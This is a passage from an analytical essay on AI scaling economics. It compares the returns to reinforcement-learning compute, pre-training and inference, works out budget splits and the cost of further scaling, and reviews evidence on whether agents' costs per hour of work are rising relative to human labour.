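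A similar calculation for RL also fails to explain the later gains. Going from o1 to o3, with ten times the RL compute and ten times the thinking, added 6.5 points. At that rate, gaining the next 27 points by scaling these alone would have taken about 16,000 times as much of both. OpenAI can't have increased its RL compute by nearly that much in 19 months, so better base models, better recipes or other methods must have produced much of the gain.

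Post-training still made a difference in 2026. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as the unreleased model but scored 3.6 points higher.

Pre-training and RL also affect each other. Cursor gave a smaller open model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then ran identical RL on each version. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. This agrees with the chess experiments, in which RL worked better on models pre-trained on more games. OpenAI's better base models may therefore have made its RL more effective too, and that shared gain cannot be assigned to one stage by subtraction.

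### Has progress slowed?

Slower growth in RL compute should eventually slow progress even if the slope of the curve stays the same. From o1 to o3, RL compute grew tenfold in four months. If it can grow only as fast as overall training compute, as Epoch AI expected, it will increase about fourfold a year. At Ord's slope, the o1-to-o3 pace would add 45 points a year, and the fourfold pace would add 9.

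Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The article links this roughly to reasoning models and RL. But April was five months before OpenAI announced o1, so reasoning models can't explain the start of the speed-up unless the estimated date is somewhat early. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. One would expect this difference if RL on checkable tasks caused the speed-up.

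In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published in January 2026, industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) confidently attributed major capability gains to more RL compute. Their explanation is plausible for the previous year, when OpenAI's pre-training loss was nearly flat. But the paper appeared a month before the break that Cotra and Denain found in the same data, so the explanation can't be assumed to hold for the rest of 2026.

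On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's models gained about 2.0 points a month from GPT-4o to o3 and about 1.4 points a month from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This looks like the slowdown Ord expected, especially because pre-training was improving in the second period. But OpenAI may have got an unusually large gain when it first introduced reasoning, and a rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen.

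Anthropic's models don't show the same pattern. They gained about 1.8 points a month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5. The score among Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, or 3.5 points a month. There was no general slowdown by December 2026, but that doesn't refute Ord, who by February had predicted appreciable slowing only from 2027.

Developers' views on RL differ. Pachocki describes most methods other than pre-training as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pre-training produces, and proposes that companies agree on limits to AI development based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan replied that such limits would push companies towards more RL. As 机器之心 reports the argument, companies would combine smaller, cheaper base models with much more intensive RL.

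Kaplan evidently thinks that RL can still improve models, which is evidence against RL being close to exhausted. His view is weaker evidence about how steeply performance rises with RL compute. A company that could not improve its base models might turn to RL even if it gained little for the compute used, and each step of RL would take less compute with a smaller base model. Both scientists were also arguing for a policy, and their emphasis on one stage of training suits the policy each prefers.

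### The mathematics results of 2026

The most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check and RL ought to work best. None of them can be credited to RL in particular, because between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI improved its base models and had its systems think for longer and work in larger teams. Without knowing the RL compute for each model, outsiders can't tell how much RL contributed.

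GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, up from about 5% for the best model when Epoch AI introduced these problems in July 2025. A gain of more than 90 points in 14 months rules out any claim that reasoning models had stopped improving, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki links OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This suggests that a better base model mattered, although the same model presumably also had better RL.

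The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in September relied heavily on inference. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of continuous work for a single agent. The result fits Ord's expectation that progress would depend increasingly on inference. It also fits the opposing view that RL makes large amounts of inference worthwhile, because 10,000 copies of GPT-4o would probably not have found the proof in any amount of time.

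In results from October, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about one in eleven. Most of the problems were given with a single prompt, which means that nobody had to guide the model through them. This doesn't show that the model used little inference compute, since one prompt can start hours of work.

Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that an internal version of Astra produced an earlier set of ten proofs, solving problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI did estimate the cost of these proofs, at under $2,000 each using GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. Willison points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. If only one attempt in eleven had worked, as in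 October, each solution would have cost up to about $22,000.

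## Gains per tenfold increase and gains per dollar

If RL has half the slope of inference, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises a score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. RL can still be the cheaper way to raise the score, because ten times a small RL bill can be much less than three times a large bill for running the model. How long RL stays cheaper depends on the sizes of the two bills.

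### Ten times a small amount

As a round-number example, Ord supposes that RL for o1 took 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Using ten times as much RL for o3 would then raise total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, an increase of about 9%. Getting the same performance gain from longer thinking would take about three times as many tokens per answer, which would triple the cost of serving each one. Ord calls the extra RL a great deal for a company with as many users as OpenAI.

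Scaling RL tenfold becomes worse value as RL grows, because it multiplies total training compute by a larger factor. If RL takes *r* times as much compute as pre-training, that factor is (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*).

| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after ten times the RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% of pre-training | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
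| Equal to pre-training | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| Ten times pre-training | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

From the first row to the third, the slope of the RL curve stays the same and only the price of increasing RL compute changes.

The table counts FLOP, but RL costs more per FLOP than pre-training, as DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero suggested. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training. For RL, it assumes 5% to 20% in one passage and 1% to 10% in another. The middles of those ranges make RL two to seven times as expensive per FLOP. A developer that uses equal FLOP for both would already spend most of its training money on RL, and another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the training bill by seven to nine rather than 5.5.

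### When more RL is the cheaper option

Let *R* be the cost of the RL run and *D* the cost of running the model for all of its users until the next model replaces it. Ten times the RL adds 9*R*. The equivalent increase in thinking is √10, or 3.16 times the tokens, which adds 2.16*D*. More RL is cheaper when

9*R* < 2.16*D*, or *R* < 0.24*D*.

Two invented developers have both spent $50 million on RL. One has few users and the other has many.

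| | Few users | Many users |
|---|---|---|
| RL bill | $50 million | $50 million |
| Deployment bill | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Extra cost of ten times the RL | $450 million | $450 million |
| Extra cost of 3.16 times the tokens | $216 million | $10.8 billion |

The developer with few users should let its model think for longer. For the developer with many users, RL is the better purchase, because it costs one twenty-fourth as much as longer thinking. A second tenfold increase in RL would also be worth buying, since it would add $4.5 billion, still well below the $10.8 billion cost of longer thinking, but a third would add $45 billion.

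Increasing RL by a factor of *k* is equivalent to increasing tokens by a factor of √*k*, and the two cost the same when *R* = *D*/(√*k* + 1). A 100-fold increase in RL in one step is worth buying only if the RL bill is below 9% of the deployment bill. The limit is 41% for a doubling and approaches 50% for very small increases. For the developer with few users, the RL bill is already 50% of the deployment bill, so no increase in RL would be cheaper than the equivalent increase in thinking.

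Misreading the o1 chart would change the break-even much less than it would change the figure of 10,000. The limit for a tenfold increase is 0.40*D* if the ratio of slopes is 1.5 and 0.21*D* if the ratio is 2.2.

It is harder to apply this to actual spending, because companies don't report RL separately. Epoch AI has collected spending figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their prospectuses. The R&D figures include experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The table below uses OpenAI's and MiniMax's shares to give a range for Anthropic, and relies on a guess that half of the spending on final runs went to RL.

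| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | RL in final runs, if half | RL as a multiple of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.2–0.5 billion | 0.07–0.17 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $16 million | 0.42 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $11 million | 1.25 |

If these guesses are right, Anthropic resembled the hypothetical developer with many users, and ten times more RL would have been cheaper for it than the equivalent increase in thinking. The two smaller companies were past the break-even point. MiniMax's figure is especially rough because a video model accounted for about 40% of its training compute.

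The comparison depends on whether the experiments have to grow along with the final run. Anthropic's RL looks cheap only because the table leaves out most of the company's R&D spending. If half of that spending supported RL and all of that half had to rise tenfold, *R* would be about $2 billion, or three quarters of the inference bill, and longer thinking would easily be the better value. Josh You at Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that reasoning training might not scale as far as expected if the research overhead persisted. The overhead probably doesn't persist in full, since a developer can test recipes in small runs and scale up only the one that works, as Khatri and colleagues did with ScaleRL.

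Two smaller corrections favour longer thinking. Longer chains of thought don't multiply the cost of reading the user's input, so part of *D* stays the same. And if a developer replaces its model every four months, it has only four months of deployment to recover the cost of the RL run, unless the next model inherits what this one learned.

### Dividing one budget

A developer doesn't have to choose one or the other. Suppose it has a fixed budget for RL and inference together, and that the score follows Ord's straight lines:

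score = constant + *a* × log₁₀(*R*) + *b* × log₁₀(*D*), with *a* = *b*/2.

One more dollar of RL raises the score in proportion to *a*/*R*, and one more dollar of inference raises it in proportion to *b*/*D*. If these differ, moving a dollar from one to the other improves the score without costing anything. The best split is therefore where *a*/*R* = *b*/*D*, which gives

*R*/*D* = *a*/*b* = 1/2.

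So one third of the money goes to RL and two thirds to inference, whatever the size of the budget. RL spending is therefore 50% of inference spending, the same limit that the break-even approaches for very small increases.

Epoch AI proved a more general version of the result in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. If β orders of magnitude of training can replace α orders of magnitude of inference, the cheapest way to reach a given performance is to spend α/(α + β) of the budget on training. Two orders of magnitude of RL replace one of inference, so RL's share is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. The proof requires the exchange rate to hold only near the developer's current position, which matters because nobody has measured it over the whole range. The proof also assumes that the developer can predict how much people will use the model.

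With a budget of $300 million, the split is $100 million for RL and $200 million for inference. If the budget grows to $3 billion, both should grow tenfold, which at Ord's slopes adds 15 + 30 = 45 points. Putting all the new money into inference would add only about 35 points, and putting it all into RL would add about 22. Even with half the slope, RL should still get a large share, because the first dollars moved into a small RL budget increase it by many orders of magnitude.

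On a fixed budget, the number of customers doesn't change how much moving money between RL and inference helps or hurts. Ten times as many customers would leave each answer with a tenth of the thinking, but the effect of moving money would be the same. If answer length is fixed instead, the number of customers changes the size of the deployment bill, and so how far a developer is from the best split.

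On LessWrong, Ord wrote that the 1:2 ratio applies to orders of magnitude, not to spending. In that calculation, inference grows 100-fold for every tenfold increase in RL, so RL would become an ever smaller share of compute.

If spending starts at $100 million on RL and $200 million on inference, one such step raises it to $1 billion and $20 billion, and RL's share falls from 33% to 5%. If both slopes stay constant, the score rises by 75 points. Splitting the same $21 billion into $7 billion for RL and $14 billion for inference would raise it by 83 points, on a test where scores can rise that much, so constant slopes don't lead to Ord's ratio.

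Ord's ratio of two orders of magnitude of inference to one of RL does follow from other assumptions. One is that the difficulty of adding orders of magnitude grows with the square of their number, equally for RL and inference. If *r* and *t* are the orders of magnitude added to RL and inference, minimising *r*² + *t*² for a fixed gain of 15*r* + 30*t* gives *t* = 2*r*. But the cost of chips rises tenfold with each order of magnitude, much faster than a square. The ratio would also follow if each tenfold increase in RL taught the model to use chains 100 times as long, and neither the training nor the longer chains were any use alone. That is closer to Ord's view that RL mainly makes long thinking productive, though OpenAI described o3 as having ten times more of both than o1, rather than 100 times more inference.

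In February 2026, Ord suggested a 3:1:2 division between pre-training, RL and inference, which agrees with the constant-slope calculation. His exchange rates imply slopes of 45, 15 and 30 points respectively, and the best division of spending is in the same proportion. Spending on RL and inference then grows at the same rate, so RL keeps its share.

It is unclear whether the best share stays constant. Shen and colleagues found that it rose in their chess experiments, which divided compute between RL and pre-training. For a model with 20 million weights, RL's share of the compute in the best runs climbed from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At small budgets, the model was too poorly pre-trained for RL to help much, while at larger ones extra pre-training had diminishing returns. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) adds a stage in which the model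 imitates example solutions. It finds that the best RL share rises at first and then falls, while pre-training gets the largest share. When the amount of pre-training is fixed, a larger budget for the later stages shifts compute towards imitation. Neither study includes inference, but both give reason not to extrapolate a fixed split, or a steady decline, over many orders of magnitude.

### Skills with no exchange rate

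These calculations assume that a developer can buy the same improvement in more than one way. A LessWrong commenter, comparing RL with pre-training, objected that some skills come only from RL. Even if the best share of compute for RL were only 5% at 10²⁸ FLOP for skills that either method could teach, the commenter argued, RL might still take 70% of the compute. Developers would keep building environments for particular tasks that ordinary text doesn't teach, and those skills might be worth more than a slight improvement in the others. The commenter also expected natural text to run out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pre-training, after which developers would have less reason to spend money on pre-training instead of RL.

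The same objection applies to inference. As Epoch AI pointed out, RL has enabled models to do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. For such a task, no increase in tokens would match the effect of the extra RL, so 9*R* shouldn't be compared with 2.16*D*. The developer has to ask instead whether the new skill would bring in more than 9*R* in revenue.

In 2026 a tenfold increase in RL spending could easily have paid for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year, as demand surged for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks. If Anthropic was spending the $0.2–0.5 billion on RL guessed above, a tenfold increase would have added $1.8–4.5 billion. RL doesn't account for all of the new revenue, and serving customers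 has its own costs, but a quarter of that revenue would have covered the full $4.5 billion.

The one-to-two split is therefore best understood as a rule for skills the model already has to some degree, where more RL training and more inference compute both help. A developer that also wants new skills will spend more on RL than that split, even though RL's slope is unchanged.

### How much more RL anyone can buy

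Ord's forecast rests on his argument that scaling RL further will cost far more than it has so far. In October 2025 he estimated that developers had already scaled RL roughly a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. Ord used Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, as an example. To scale its training a million-fold, xAI would have to replace each GPU with five data centres as large as the existing one, and then use five years of the world's electricity.

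Money gives the same answer. Suppose an RL run costs $250 million, within the range that Amodei said companies were heading for.

| Increase in RL | Cost at today's prices | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $2.5 billion | A tenth of OpenAI's likely R&D compute budget for 2026 |
| 100 times | $25 billion | All of that budget |
| 10,000 times | $2.5 trillion | More than twice the yearly spending on AI chips and data centres |
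| 1,000,000 times | $250 trillion | More than twice the world's yearly output |

The table's R&D budget is half of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that commitment and that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

Ord is clearly right about the million-fold increase, at least for this decade. Even if chips kept getting cheaper at the recent rate for ten years, it would still cost about $4.6 trillion. But it is much less certain that a jump comparable to a new GPT generation takes a million times more RL. If it takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more, as Jacob expected, the cost after the same ten years would be between $5 billion and $46 billion. The table fits Ord's nearer forecast better. A tenfold increase is affordable, and a hundredfold increase is just about conceivable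 for the richest companies.

The speed of growth matters as well as the limit. In May 2025, Josh You calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, matching theirs. Growth could stall earlier if developers couldn't find or write enough varied problems.

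Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slightly higher estimate, with training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have published little about closed models since early 2025, but most of the 2026 Claude models reportedly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so recent runs may have fallen behind the trend.

The table shows what several growth rates would mean for RL if it kept a constant share of training. The last column uses Ord's slope of 15 points.

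| Growth in RL compute | Time for a tenfold increase | Time for a million-fold increase | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months, as from o1 to o3 | 4 months | 2 years | 45 |
| 5 times a year, the trend in training compute | 17 months | 9 years | 10 |
| 4 times a year, OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 20 months | 10 years | 9 |
| 2.5 times a year, the trend in new AI chip capacity | 2.5 years | 15 years | 6 |
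| 1.49 times a year, with a flat budget and improving chips | 5.8 years | 35 years | 3 |

The drop from the first row to the second is the slowdown Josh You predicted, and it happens with no change in how well RL works. RL can improve faster than the lower rows show for a while by taking compute from other parts of development. If RL already uses half of the final training run's compute, taking the rest would only double its share. Experiments could supply more, because final runs account for only about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending. Spending the entire R&D compute budget on final runs would allow them to be four to ten times as large, but would end the research that makes each run worth doing.

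The faster rates will be hard to sustain. Most of the fivefold annual growth in training compute has come from higher spending, with training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Longer training runs have also contributed. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. Without longer runs, fivefold growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips at once. Limits on training time especially affect RL, because the model must finish writing its answers before the developer can use them to update the weights. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI didn't scale GPT-5's post-training further partly because doing so would have taken longer, at a time of strong market pressure.

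Leading companies have so far increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the chip industry's output. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year. If they have 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

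From then on, fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It expects progress to slow but not stop, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and companies can train new models on the compute they already have.

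## What longer thinking costs in deployed systems

If RL runs become too expensive to keep growing, a developer can still let its models think for longer. Ord doubts that this can lead to much further progress, because customers would have to pay for the extra tokens every time they use the model. Whether he is right depends on how much customers would pay and how quickly an ability gets cheaper after a model first achieves it.

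### A thousand dollars a day

In the LessWrong comments on his October 2025 essay, Ord wrote that an inference bill grows with the time a model stays in service, the number of users, and how much each of them uses it. A developer that puts 100 times as much compute into each answer therefore has to earn roughly 100 times as much from each one.

Ord then applied this reasoning to ordinary consumers, many of whom pay $20 a month for AI, which he rounds up to $1 a day. He estimates that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation takes 1,000 times the inference, which would raise the price to $1,000 a day. Ord thinks most people would stop at about $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, which is already much more than they pay for a computer and a phone. Even $30 a day, about the full cost of owning a car, is only 30 times the current price. At $10 a day, consumers could fund one tenfold increase in inference.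 After that, the compute behind each answer could grow only as fast as inference gets cheaper, which Ord put at half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year.

Ord was answering a commenter who expected people to pay more because models that can do longer and more complex tasks are worth more. Ord allowed that some industrial users, such as programmers, might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much per query, but he was sceptical. He thought that scaling had paid for itself so far because companies could add users and queries, and that neither helps when each query costs more.

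They may both be right, about different customers. Somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes will have much the same questions next year, and a slightly better answer isn't worth $1,000. A software company that can hand an AI a day's work instead of an hour's would otherwise pay an engineer to do it. One Effective Altruism Forum user reported that their monthly spending on AI had risen from a few hundred dollars to a few thousand within a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI doesn't charge itself those prices, though, so this is better evidence of how useful the agents are than of what anyone would pay for them.

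### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepted that the cost per use can be high at first but doubted that it stays high. It estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. Suppose it costs $50,000 to have the first capable AI perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model. The same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later, and $500 to $2,000 the year after that.

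The cost is falling for several reasons. Developers use distillation, training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Better software produces each token with less compute, newer models need fewer tokens, and chips are getting cheaper. Epoch AI's main example is the change from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath between April and December 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth as many tokens for a similar score, but each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold. Over those eight months, that is a rate of about fivefold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

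Others have since measured the trend with more data. In *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model used with archived price lists. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on OTIS Mock AIME. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the price had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The steepest estimate, in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, is that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year before.

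Token prices alone have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or about fourfold a year.

The table applies these rates to Ord's consumer. An improvement that costs $1,000 a day has to become 100 times cheaper to cost $10 a day.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Time to become 100 times cheaper |
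|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Inference | 3.2 times | 4 years |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | The median token | about 4 times | 3.4 years |
| Epoch AI | A given capability | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 1.9 years |
| Roodman | A given score on five benchmarks | 13 times | 1.8 years |
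| CatalystNeuro | A given level of capability | 30 times | 1.4 years |

Ord's $1,000-a-day improvement would reach ordinary consumers after a delay of one to four years. The delay slows progress, but only temporarily for any particular ability.

The spread in the table depends partly on which abilities are measured. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Newly reached abilities start out expensive, so their prices have further to fall, which suggests that the kind of cost Ord worries about may drop quickly.

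Some of the fall in prices is also unrelated to compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open ones, which sell close to cost because any company may host them. On GPQA Diamond, prices for the two groups fell at similar rates, but on OTIS Mock AIME, prices for open models fell more slowly, by 4.7-fold a year. They attribute the difference to competition reducing profit margins. After removing that effect and the fall in hardware prices, they attribute the remaining fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms, which is close to Ord's half an order of magnitude.

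A company can lower its prices by cutting its margin, but only until the margin reaches zero. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes one such price cut. OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and lowered the price to $1.20 five weeks later. Without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same price per token as the model it replaced.

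Epoch AI has two further reservations about its estimate. Models below some size may not work well as general agents, however they are trained, so the fall in price could slow. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If so, the price of a given capability has fallen less than the price of a given benchmark score.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

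The newest models can get more expensive to use even as every old task gets cheaper. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether this was happening to the agents that METR tests. Their time horizons had been growing exponentially for years, but METR's headline figures leave out what the work costs. If horizons and costs both triple each year, agents stay as competitive with people as before. If costs grow faster, the record-setting agents become what Ord called "the Formula 1 of AI performance", too expensive for most customers to use.

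Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of having it complete a task at its 50% time horizon by the time the task takes a person. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of two hours, so if a task of that length cost $10, the model's hourly cost would be $5.

Ord derived the figures from a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR keeps each model running until its performance has clearly stopped improving, and sometimes long after. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent on a task, with both axes logarithmic. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight diagonal line. Ord moved that line until it just touched a model's curve. The model costs least per hour at the point of contact, which he calls the "sweet spot". Beyond it, he marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more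 lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its curve flattens out |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human software engineer | $120 | |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable growth in spending, and that practical use of agents would fall further behind the headline horizons over time.

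Ord acknowledged that the data were thin. The chart covered a handful of models, and he had neither fitted trend lines nor plotted hourly cost against release date. OpenAI's models also looked suspiciously expensive. METR had estimated their costs from o1's prices, and Ord thought the true figures might be several times lower. OpenAI's models were closer to the others in a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars. The possible overestimate is a serious problem for the trend because OpenAI's models were the most expensive in the comparison.

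Epoch AI objected that every model Ord analyzed was the best available when it came out, so his analysis can't show how quickly the same work gets cheaper afterwards. That is true, but Ord was asking about the newest models, and METR's record horizons always come from those.

### Bigger tasks or more compute for the same task

A longer task should cost more, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for a day's. This was the central point of Greenblatt's February 2026 reply. Inference bills can rise because models take on larger tasks, or because they use more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second case. The test is the cost ratio, the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of having a person do it.

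Here is an invented example with an engineer who charges $120 an hour:

| | Task length | Human cost | AI cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | 3% |
| New model A | 4 hours | $480 | $14.40 | 3% |
| New model B | 4 hours | $480 | $144 | 30% |

Both new models have four times the horizon of the old one, and both cost more. Developers could repeat the step to model A many times without making AI less competitive with people, but they could repeat the step to model B only once more at most, because a second tenfold rise would take the ratio to 300%.

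Greenblatt illustrated his argument with charts of made-up data. He expected a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length, as a person's does, until the model nears the limit of its ability and extra compute achieves less. A better model would keep costs proportional for longer tasks. In areas where answers are easy to check, he guessed that, over a wide range, doubling the horizon takes eight times the compute, so each doubling makes the model's cost relative to a human's four times higher. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise in relative cost. One likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thought some of the key advances came from using far more compute relative to human cost.

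Ord replied the same day with objections based on METR's actual curves. Some rise much faster at the start than Greenblatt assumed, with the time horizon growing as at least the fifth power of compute. The curves for OpenAI's models also cross, so o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 on a small budget. Even a model that beats another at every budget can have a higher hourly cost at its sweet spot. Ord agreed that some inference scaling is problematic and some is fine, but wasn't sure that Greenblatt had found the right way to tell them apart.

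Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what a model had achieved when METR cut it off, not the best it can do on each budget. An agent that leaves an essential step until its budget is nearly gone, as GPT-5 does, looks useless on a small budget and then suddenly improves. An agent that knew its budget in advance would plan differently. Ord conceded the point, which also weakens his own analysis because the sweet spots depend on the shape of those curves.

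The cost ratio also values work at what a person would charge for it, so a task twice as long counts as worth twice as much. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum told Ord that this was an implausible simplification. An agent that finishes a whole project unsupervised may be worth more than one that finishes each piece and waits for instructions. If so, deploying such an agent could still be profitable even as the cost ratio rises.

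### Cost ratios on METR's tasks

A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post suggested an easy check of whether inference costs were doubling faster than time horizons. A study posted later in 2026 on LessWrong and Redwood Research's blog made the comparison in more detail, using METR's public records of individual runs.

Its author estimated the cost of each run by multiplying its tokens by the model's price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, then divided that cost by METR's figure for the human cost of the same task. For each model, the author kept the tasks it had completed successfully that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. The median cost ratio for recent leading models was about 3%. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours across the models in the study.

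To check whether the horizons were growing because of a few very expensive successes on long tasks, the author compared successful runs of different lengths. The cost ratio fell with length, probably because a model succeeds only on those long tasks that happen to be cheap for it.

The most telling test puts a cap on spending. The author fitted one S-curve to a model's chance of passing a task of a given length, and another to the chance that a passing run costs less than the cap. The product of the two is the chance that the model passes affordably:

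P(pass and affordable) = P(pass) × P(affordable, given a pass).

The affordable time horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a given cost cap. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of human cost. The tightest cap allows $3.75 for work that would cost $120 if an engineer did it. Some models never met that cap, but enough recent ones did to keep the trend almost as fast.

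This is strong evidence against Ord's reading of METR's trend. In February 2026, Ord said that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending, which would hardly show up in a benchmark that ignores cost. If spending relative to human cost had been driving the trend, a tight cap on that spending should have slowed it a lot.

The study also explains why Ord's figures came out so high. The horizontal axis of METR's chart shows a budget, the most a model may spend on any one task, and most tasks use much less. A model's 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to all of its results, so successes on much longer tasks raise it. GPT-5's median cost was $1.29 on the one-to-two-hour tasks it completed. But it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range on METR's chart, because the budget has to cover its successes on longer tasks. Ord's method therefore divides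 roughly the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

Ord's method gives hourly costs of $5 to $59 when applied to the study's data, which is 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. The error varies so much between models that it could easily hide a trend or create a false one. Ord commented on a draft of the study, though that doesn't mean he agreed with it.

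### Failures, retries and checking

The 3% figure is less certain than the finding that there is no trend. OpenRouter's prices can differ from a developer's own, and METR recorded only total tokens, so the author assumed an even split between input and output. For some models, the author had to use the price of a similar model. METR also lacks reliable human completion times for some tasks, so it uses experts' estimates or its own testing times. If those estimates were double the true times for the longest tasks, the newest models' true cost ratio would be twice the reported one, and a rising trend could look flat.

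Counting only successful runs makes AI look even cheaper. At its 50% horizon, a model fails half the time, so if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success costs 6% of the human price instead of 3%. Failed runs are expensive for some reasoning models, including o1 and o3. Including those runs raised these models' ratios of AI cost to human cost, but there was still no upward trend across models.

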